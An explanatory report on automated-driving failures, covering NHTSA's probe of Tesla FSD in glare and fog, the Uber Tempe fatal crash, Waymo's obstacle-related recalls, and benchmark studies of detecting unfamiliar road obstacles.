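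In late November the sun sets there at about a quarter past five, so it would have been close to the horizon. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same moment, because both face the same way through the same windscreen, and the driver is then a poor backup for the camera. Radar doesn't depend on light, but it might not have prevented this crash, because the 4Runner was standing still. At motorway speed the software might have discarded the echo from a stationary vehicle, as Ford's cruise control is designed to do.

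### Nine crashes and an uncertain total

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

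The suspected defect is now that the system's degradation detection fails to recognise an impaired view and warn the driver appropriately. This is narrower than a failure to react, because a system that gave timely warnings could be free of the defect even if it could hardly detect a vehicle in fog.

By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first investigation. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either didn't recognise the problem or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never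 detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the Arizona crash and one day after it submitted its report of that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA's opening summary for the engineering analysis extends the concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and lists six more recent incidents to examine.

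The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for some periods.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes, because NHTSA receives no report when the system warns a driver in fog and the driver slows down and avoids a crash. Even if the system worked 99 times in 100, almost all the cases in NHTSA's file would be failures. Dividing crashes by total mileage would understate the failure rate in poor visibility. On a call with investors in April 2026, Tesla's head of Autopilot software said that customers would soon have driven 10 billion miles with FSD, according to a transcript on Equibles, but most of those miles were presumably in good visibility. An estimate would need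 the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests. In one, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear light, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Engineers could compare these distances with the distance a car needs to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop under hard braking. If fog kept the system from detecting a parked truck until it was 50 metres away, the car could not stop in time, whatever the system's threshold for braking.

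NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and to disengage. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond travels 45 metres before braking and needs about 101 metres in all to stop, so the alert has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If it comes only two seconds before, the car hits the obstacle at about 26 metres per second. The system has to alert the driver when visibility falls, before anyone knows whether the road ahead is blocked.

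Another question is which conditions the system cannot recognise. The software can't identify these while the car is moving, but Tesla could find many of them afterwards. A car's later images often show what was ahead a few seconds earlier, so engineers can use them to check whether the system missed a vehicle while registering no loss of visibility.

In the letter, NHTSA asks about two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appear to be an older and a newer classifier for impaired views. For each, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained, how many correct and incorrect decisions the software made, and where Tesla set the cutoff.

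A higher cutoff would reduce false alerts but would also delay or remove some correct ones, the same trade-off as with a threshold for braking. Suppose, using invented figures, that the view is impaired in 10 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. The software detects 95% of the impaired minutes but also raises an alert in 2% of the clear ones, giving about 10 correct alerts and 20 false ones. If two alerts in three are false, drivers will probably start to ignore them.

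In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, possibly because it was concerned about nuisance alerts. A silent yellow message may suit a slight loss of visibility, but a driver looking elsewhere can easily miss it. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and requests any studies of how it affected drivers. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more obstacles.

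Tesla had earlier given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to the changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence of what it contains. It might describe cases in which radar would have detected a vehicle that the cameras missed, but it could equally concern a few unusual situations or an argument that Tesla's engineers later rejected.

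The letter also quotes 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla relies on drivers to take over when visibility falls, but drivers who believe such statements have less reason to do so.

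### What a camera can recover in glare and fog

In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", which NHTSA says Tesla described as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The investor newsletter *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (InvestAnswers, 2025) took the claim to cover fog and darkness too. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description. The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed image.

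Using raw sensor readings could help with some glare. Suppose a sensor records brightness in 4,096 steps, and ordinary processing reduces these to 256 in the final picture. If the processing shows everything above step 3,000 as white, a white truck at 3,400 and a bright sky at 3,700 look identical in the picture. The raw readings still differ, so a network trained on them could find the truck's outline.

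Glare strong enough to push both readings to the top of the scale makes them the same in the raw data too, and no later processing can separate them. The camera would need a shorter exposure, which lets in less light. NHTSA acknowledges that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. Compensation works less well when a dirty windscreen scatters sunlight across the image, because a shorter exposure dims the truck as much as the scattered light.

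In fog, random variation in the light limits what a camera can detect. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average will typically vary by about 100, the square root of that number. When visibility is 100 metres, a dark truck 150 metres away keeps about 1% of its contrast, so each of its pixels collects about 100 fewer photons than the fog around it. That difference is no larger than the random variation in a single pixel. But the truck covers roughly 100 pixels, and averaging them reduces the variation to about 10, so the truck becomes detectable in principle. Raw sensor readings are useful because a 1% difference amounts to only one or two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture.

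When visibility is 50 metres, the same truck keeps about 0.01% of its contrast. The difference is then about one photon per pixel, while the variation after averaging is still about 10. Software would need to average almost 600 images to make the difference three times the variation. That would take 19 seconds at 30 images a second, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second would reach the truck in five. The truck would regain 1% of its contrast only at about 75 metres, leaving the software roughly 0.6 seconds to decide to brake.

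These figures are optimistic because they assume perfectly even fog. Real fog is patchy, and dust thrown up by a vehicle is patchier still, so its swirls can easily be more visible than the faint outline of a truck.

Photon counting may also depend on the car's hardware. On the April 2026 call, an analyst asked whether it had required new cameras. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, replied that the company had changed the cameras some months earlier, that newer cars had them and that NHTSA's filing concerned older ones. Transport Topics reported that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles, which contradicts the transcript. Another executive said that recent software makes FSD unavailable if residue or something similar obscures a camera's view, and Musk added that owners then have to clean the inside of the windscreen. This check is useful, and clean glass scatters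 less sunlight, but it addresses dirt on the car, and fog and dust can impair the view even through a clean windscreen.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla has good arguments against using radar. Ordinary car radar can't reliably tell a stopped truck from a bridge, so it may add little protection against stopped vehicles, and the Ford's radar was of almost no use in Philadelphia. Combining sensors also takes engineering effort that could go into improving the cameras' software.

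Cost is another argument for using only cameras. On Tesla's April 2025 earnings call (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025), Musk estimated that a Tesla costs perhaps a fifth or a quarter as much as a Waymo robotaxi, which carries more expensive sensors. A cheaper system can reach far more drivers, and Tesla can learn from the larger fleet. But this is a better argument against lidar and large sensor arrays than against one forward radar, which many ordinary cars already have for cruise control.

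Musk's claim about the signal-to-noise ratio depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. Software that used the correct likelihood ratio for every radar reading would give no weight to worthless ones, so adding radar could not make its decisions worse on average. In practice, radar does harm when the software gives its readings too much weight, and Tesla may well have found that its cars drove better without radar in ordinary conditions. But most driving takes place in good visibility, so radar could make driving worse on average and still be the better sensor in fog.

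On the 2025 call, Musk said that cameras with a neural network would have "the same strengths and weaknesses" as eyes with a brain. Glare had already caused one collision on the Arizona motorway before the Tesla arrived, so a system with human weaknesses would be expected to crash there too. People do have the advantage that they usually notice when the sun is dazzling them and can lower a visor or slow down, though many don't slow down enough.

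Radar would be most useful in crashes like the additional ones in NHTSA's review, in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead. Radar could have tracked that vehicle through fog or glare if it was moving fast enough to stand out from the stationary scenery. If the vehicle had stopped, a radar echo might not have justified hard braking, but the car could still have slowed down or warned the driver. NHTSA's summaries don't give the speeds of the vehicles ahead, so it's unclear from them how many of the crashes radar would have prevented.

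### Developments since the request

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December there appeared to be no published reply, and no report that NHTSA had closed the investigation or that Tesla had recalled the cars. Tesla may have replied confidentially, which the rules allow for business secrets.

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of drivers. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list improved speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the higher-speed driving profiles. Slowing down in fog would reduce the risk even if the cameras detected no more than before. Looser monitoring, however, could make a driver slower to respond to a late alert.

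A crash on 13 October 2026 drew new attention to FSD but is weak evidence about how it performs in poor visibility. Just before midnight, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends (2026), investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that any problem with the cameras' view contributed to the crash.

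## Uber's 2018 fatal crash and Waymo's recalls over fixed obstacles

Radar would have given Tesla's cars a second source of evidence in fog. Uber's test cars had both radar and lidar, as Waymo's robotaxis do, yet both companies' cars have hit things their sensors had already detected. Driving software has to judge whether something is there, whether it will be in the car's path, and whether hitting it would matter. An error in any of these judgments can make the car drive on as if the road were clear.

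### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The woman was crossing the road from left to right, where there was no pedestrian crossing, as the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 metres per second). The table is based on the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with some distances calculated from the car's speed.

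| Time before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 99 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 51 m | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | 49 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
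| 2.5 s | 47 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the woman first, and lidar made the later detections. She becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, so the other sensors gave the software more than three extra seconds. The car could have stopped within about 40 metres, but it didn't brake for her. It slowed slightly before the impact only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

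### How the software predicted her path

The software predicted an object's path using its past positions and a goal typical of its class. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not estimate speed from a single position, so after each change it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. For most of the approach, she was to the left of the car's lane, where a stationary object posed no danger. When the classification held for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, which was also outside the car's path.

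Judging by the layout of the road, she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. Two positions a second apart would have shown this, and a straight line through them would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived. If the software had predicted this 4.2 seconds before impact, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. The braking needed rose to about 4.1 metres per second squared at 2.6 seconds before impact and about 8.4 at 1.2 seconds, above Uber's limit of 7.

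The lost history explains only part of the failure. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept classifying her as a bicycle while she moved about 1.6 metres sideways, yet it still predicted that she would continue along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the assumption that cyclists follow their lane than to the movement the lidar had measured.

Uber's software never classified the woman killed in Tempe as a pedestrian. Doing so would have helped, but only if the classification had been consistent. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a marked crossing. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's measured movement, as long as the classification didn't change.

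Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB that they saw such crossings routinely. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians crossing in one day along about 500 feet of road that included the crash site, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. If software gives an event a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the sensors detect afterwards. If the software had given crossing even a small probability, the pedestrian's sideways movement could have raised that probability.

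The software could also have considered several classifications at once. Suppose it had estimated a 75% chance that the object was a vehicle or bicycle and a 25% chance that it was a pedestrian (all figures here are invented). If 2% of vehicles and bicycles and 60% of pedestrians in that position would enter the car's lane, the probability that the object would do so is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 60%, or 16.5%. Software that considers only the most likely class gets 2%, because it discards the less likely but more dangerous possibility, as a detector discards a low-scoring box in a camera image.

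At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software finally placed her partly in the car's lane, but it classified her as a stationary object. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

### One second without braking

The software then detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very rapid increase in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over during that time. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

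This concern had some basis. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. The evidence from Zoox, another robotaxi company, is more direct. NHTSA investigated four crashes in which Zoox cars braked suddenly and unexpectedly and other vehicles hit them from behind. Three people were injured, and Zoox issued a recall.

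Uber's software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, whereas Ford's can warn the driver on weaker evidence than it needs to brake. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert a second earlier would probably have been too late for the operator to stop the car.

If the hazard remained after the delay and the software could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as Uber allowed. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Recognizing a hazard late could therefore lead to weaker braking. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

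Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut that speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes could have reached full force at once. But Uber also limited the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the delay. The wrong path predictions in the preceding four seconds therefore mattered more than the suppression of braking.

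The Volvo's own collision warning and AEB, which used only a camera and radar, might have done better than Uber's system. Uber had disabled them during autonomous driving because their radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. AEB activated 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided a collision in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

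The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

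### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's past positions even when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a marked crossing. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It also let braking build up four times as fast and put a second operator back in the car. It kept Volvo's AEB switched on after changing the frequency of its own radars.

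Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected the errors, but engineers can more easily fix software for a crash they already know in detail than for a future one.

Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Stopping from 25 mph takes less than a third of the distance needed from 45 mph, so the software can wait for better evidence before it brakes. The change might still have caused more needless hard braking at the earlier speed.

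### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Several of its recalls since 2024 were over obstacles or closed roads. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can usually update them without calling them in, and it had often done so before filing a recall.

| Recall filed | Situation | Vehicles covered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Towed vehicle | 444 | New software |
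| June 2024 | Pole within the road | 672 | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | Motorway construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | Closed motorway lanes | 4,488 | In development; motorway driving stopped |
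| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | New software |

The totals have risen mainly because the fleet has grown. A software fault usually affects every car that runs the same version, so a recall after one collision can cover thousands of vehicles.

In the February 2024 recall, as in Uber's crash, the car had misjudged where an object would go. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers software that predates a December 2023 release. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), that software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. A towed vehicle follows the truck pulling it, whichever way its own wheels or bonnet point, so software that predicts its path separately can easily get it wrong.

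### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only when four conditions were all met. The pole had to be within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map separating it from the driving surface. The perception system had to give it a low "damage score". The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that would make the car keep away.

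The pole had a damage score, so the system must have detected it. The filing doesn't define the score, which presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake or swerve for plastic bags and fallen leaves.

Stopping for a plastic bag is needless even when the bag is real, but the earlier rule for braking treated a stop as needless only if there was no obstacle. Suppose stopping always does harm *F*, hitting the object does harm *M*, and *p* is the probability that the object is there. Stopping is then worthwhile only if *pM* is greater than *F*. If the software sets *M* below *F*, the car will drive into the pole even if a better lidar raises *p* to 100%.

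A damage score should therefore allow for uncertainty about what the object is. If it has a 99% chance of being an empty cardboard box and a 1% chance of being a solid post, and hitting a post is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the expected harm of driving on is ten times that of stopping. A score based only on the most likely object, the box, would be close to zero.

The Robot Report says that Waymo's software update corrected the low score. Waymo also added hard road edges around poles to its maps. These keep cars away from a mapped pole even if the software scores it wrongly, but they can't do this for a temporary post put up that morning.

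### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars also hit gates and chains across the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 that included such collisions and cited seven of them. Waymo then told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

The filing attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded, but doesn't distinguish between the two, and the right repair depends on which went wrong. Either is plausible. A chain three centimetres thick spans less than a tenth of a degree at 30 metres, so it can lie between two of a lidar's scan lines or return too few points for the software to register an object. A gate is easier to detect, but the software also has to predict whether it will open before the car arrives.

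Waymo released new software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December. It says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no collision rate from before or after the update. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and it is unclear from the filing whether that car already had the update. Voice of Nigeria reported that NHTSA later closed its investigation, citing this recall and the one over the pole.

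### Water and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

The car had detected the hazard in its path but misjudged the consequences. Slowing down often makes sense when an obstacle is uncertain, because a slower impact does less harm. It helps much less with deep water, which can carry away even a slow car. Waymo had to weigh the danger of driving into deep water against the harm of stopping for shallow puddles, which are far more common and can look the same from above.

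Waymo's interim remedy restricted driving at times and places where floods were more likely. This reduces how often a car has to judge a flooded road, but doesn't change how it responds to water. The remedy also reduced service, and Waymo suspended operations in San Antonio for weeks. In May, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still in development.

A closed lane poses a different problem, because it may be physically empty. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car changing lanes to avoid a slow vehicle can therefore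 give too little weight to a row of cones, even if it has detected every one.

The June software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's motorways. Waymo then stopped motorway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update clearly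 wasn't enough, though it may have helped, since nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars avoided.

The other November recall followed a crash that resembles the loss of history at Tempe. In May 2026, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The traffic would have hidden the officer whether or not the instruction still applied, so losing sight of the officer was no evidence that it had ended. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

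### What Waymo's crash rates add

Despite these recalls, Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault. For crashes causing serious injury or death, it calculates a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes. The company bases these figures on more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

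Those last two figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have changed the percentage noticeably. But even if the cars would average nine over that distance in the long run, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo made this comparison itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed. Quartz also reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. According to Waymo, an earlier version of the analysis, with data through December 2025, used human crash rates for surface streets. Results for surface streets are weak evidence of how safely the cars drive through construction zones on motorways.

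Good overall results can also hide poor performance on a rare hazard. Suppose one kind of hazard causes 1% of human drivers' serious crashes. If a robotaxi were ten times as likely as a human to have a serious crash when it met that hazard, but 97% less likely otherwise, it would still have 87% fewer serious crashes overall. The pole, gate and chain collisions injured nobody, so they don't count in the injury figures. As with Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often the cars met such hazards.

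## Experiments on unfamiliar obstacles and on confidence that a space is empty

Benchmarks can provide miss rates, which crash reports and recall filings lack, because researchers have labelled the obstacles in the benchmark images or lidar scans. Benchmarks from the past two years show that detectors miss many ordinary vehicles in darkness and most objects that their training data didn't include. Some researchers have also tried to make detectors estimate the probability that a space is empty.

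### Ordinary vehicles in bad weather and at night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images, then tested them without further training on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table gives the truck results for YOLO11m, the detector that did best in clear weather.

| Condition | Labelled trucks | Recall | Precision |
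|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2,205 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Fog | 401 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Rain | 553 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Snow | 173 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Night | 22 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Fog did surprisingly little harm. Recall fell but precision rose, and average precision for trucks was slightly higher than in clear weather. By contrast, a detector trained on clear images lost more than half its recall in Panwar and colleagues' densest simulated fog. The fog in the real images was probably thinner.

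Darkness reduced performance far more, with all five detectors losing between 50% and 63% of their average precision at night. YOLO11m found only five of the 22 trucks, though with so few trucks its true recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Recall for cars fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and that drop is more certain because the night images contained 2,000 cars. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, found nine of the trucks, but 93% of the objects it labeled as trucks were something else. The clear images came from a different collection than the others, so different roads and cameras may explain part of the loss.

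### Objects outside the training labels

Most detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. If the list has no class for an armchair lying in the road, the software has to give the chair some other label or treat it as background. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network labelling an armchair as "road". *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows a network confidently labelling a chair "other vehicle". A car would probably brake for a chair it took for a vehicle and drive into one it took for road.

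Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

The first benchmarks used cameras. For Lost and Found (2016), researchers photographed objects they had placed on five streets. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) added new objects and images taken at night and in snow. CODA (2022) collected unusual objects from existing driving datasets, but some, such as traffic cones, may appear in a detector's training data.

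Camera software now does well on the older tests. The best method in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), has an average precision of 95% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle images, compared with 16% for flagging pixels where the network's top class has a low probability. The survey describes the available benchmarks as saturated and their street scenes as too simple. A method with high average precision can also give some obstacles very low scores. One method had an average precision of 84% on a version of Lost and Found, but to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels it would have had to flag every normal pixel too.

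Nekrasov and colleagues built STU to test lidar. On a quiet road, two people watched for traffic while a third put out objects such as a surfboard or a computer monitor, and a fourth drove at up to 50 km/h with the sensors recording. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences this way and recorded the other two in ordinary driving. They also checked that none of the test objects appeared in the training labels. A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen fall on an unfamiliar object. The best method they tried, which compares three separately trained networks, did better than chance but still poorly. Its average precision was 5%, while random scores would have given less than 0.1%.

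*OpenAD* (2024) covers more kinds of object. It has 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, with 6,597 unusual objects that the original datasets did not label, including open manhole covers and cement blocks. In scenes from nuScenes, one of the five, a camera and lidar detector called BEVFusion had a recall of 60% for categories in its training data and 0% for the rest. The recall was 0% largely because the scoring requires the right name as well as the right place. A detector that put a box around a cement block and called it a barrier would probably get no credit, though the car could still stop. Detectors that can produce any name reached about 13% for unfamiliar categories, but they also reported things like the sky as objects.

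### Why rare classes get low scores

Some objects do appear in the training data, but only a few times. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 image patches that look alike, of which 990 show shadows and ten show debris. A well-trained network will give such a patch a 1% score for debris. That score is correct if debris is equally rare among similar patches on the road, but a detector with a 25% threshold will never report the debris.

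Reweighting makes each error on a rare class count for more during training. If each piece of debris counts 100 times, the ten debris patches weigh as much as 1,000 patches, and the score rises to about 50%. The detector now reports both the debris and all 990 shadows. Reweighting hasn't made debris easier to tell from shadows, so its effect is much the same as lowering the threshold.

A network also needs enough examples to learn to tell debris from shadow, and resampling, which repeats the rare examples more often during training, can help. In *GA-EIRFS*, Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues (2026) changed only how often each scan appeared in a lidar detector's training. Average precision for bicycles on nuScenes rose from 0.306 to 0.359, and the average over all classes rose from 0.552 to 0.563. On a second dataset, the results varied between training runs, most of all for the rarest class.

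Repeating a few examples of a rare object in training can't add variety. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *FOMO-3D* that resampling and reweighting have had limited success, often at the expense of common classes. Their detector uses a vision model trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text from outside driving. This helps with objects such as construction workers, who may be rare in driving data but often appear in images on the internet. *FOMO-3D* outperformed methods trained on driving data alone, though this approach works best for rare objects that someone has thought to name.

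### What anomaly detection achieves

Anomaly detection can flag an object without identifying it, by scoring how badly it fits every class the network was trained to recognize. The simplest version uses the network's class probabilities, but these can be misleading because they always add up to 100%. To calculate them, the network gives each class a raw score, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raw scores of 8, 7 and 6 give exactly the same probabilities, although the evidence for every class is much stronger. A method called MaxLogit therefore uses the highest raw score and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar object.

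Class imbalance also causes trouble here. A low confidence score is normal for a bicycle, which is rare in the training data, but unusual for road surface, so it should count as more suspicious for road surface. Li and colleagues trained a module to make this adjustment. They also trained the network on fake obstacles, made by raising random patches of road in the training scans. The table compares their method with two that Nekrasov and colleagues had tried on the STU test set.

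| Method | Average precision | Normal points flagged when catching 95% of anomalous ones | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks compared | 5.2% | 58% | 17% |
| MaxLogit | 1.0% | 81% | 26% |
| Li and colleagues | 61.3% | 3.3% | 26% |

Li and colleagues' method produced far fewer false alarms than MaxLogit but found no more objects. An object counts as found only if the flagged region matches its outline fairly closely, so a car might still have braked for some of the 74% counted as missed.

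The fake obstacles seem to have helped more than the adjustment for class imbalance. On the validation set, average precision was 74% for the full method and 59% without the adjustment. It was 2% when the only examples of unfamiliar objects were unlabelled ones already in the training scans, such as rubbish bins and lamps. In a separate comparison using a simpler anomaly score, average precision was 57% with no adjustment, 67% with the learned adjustment and 24% with a correction based on fixed class frequencies. In camera tests by Shoeb and colleagues, training with fake obstacles made networks about two percentage points less accurate on familiar classes, but Li and colleagues' lidar network lost almost no accuracy.

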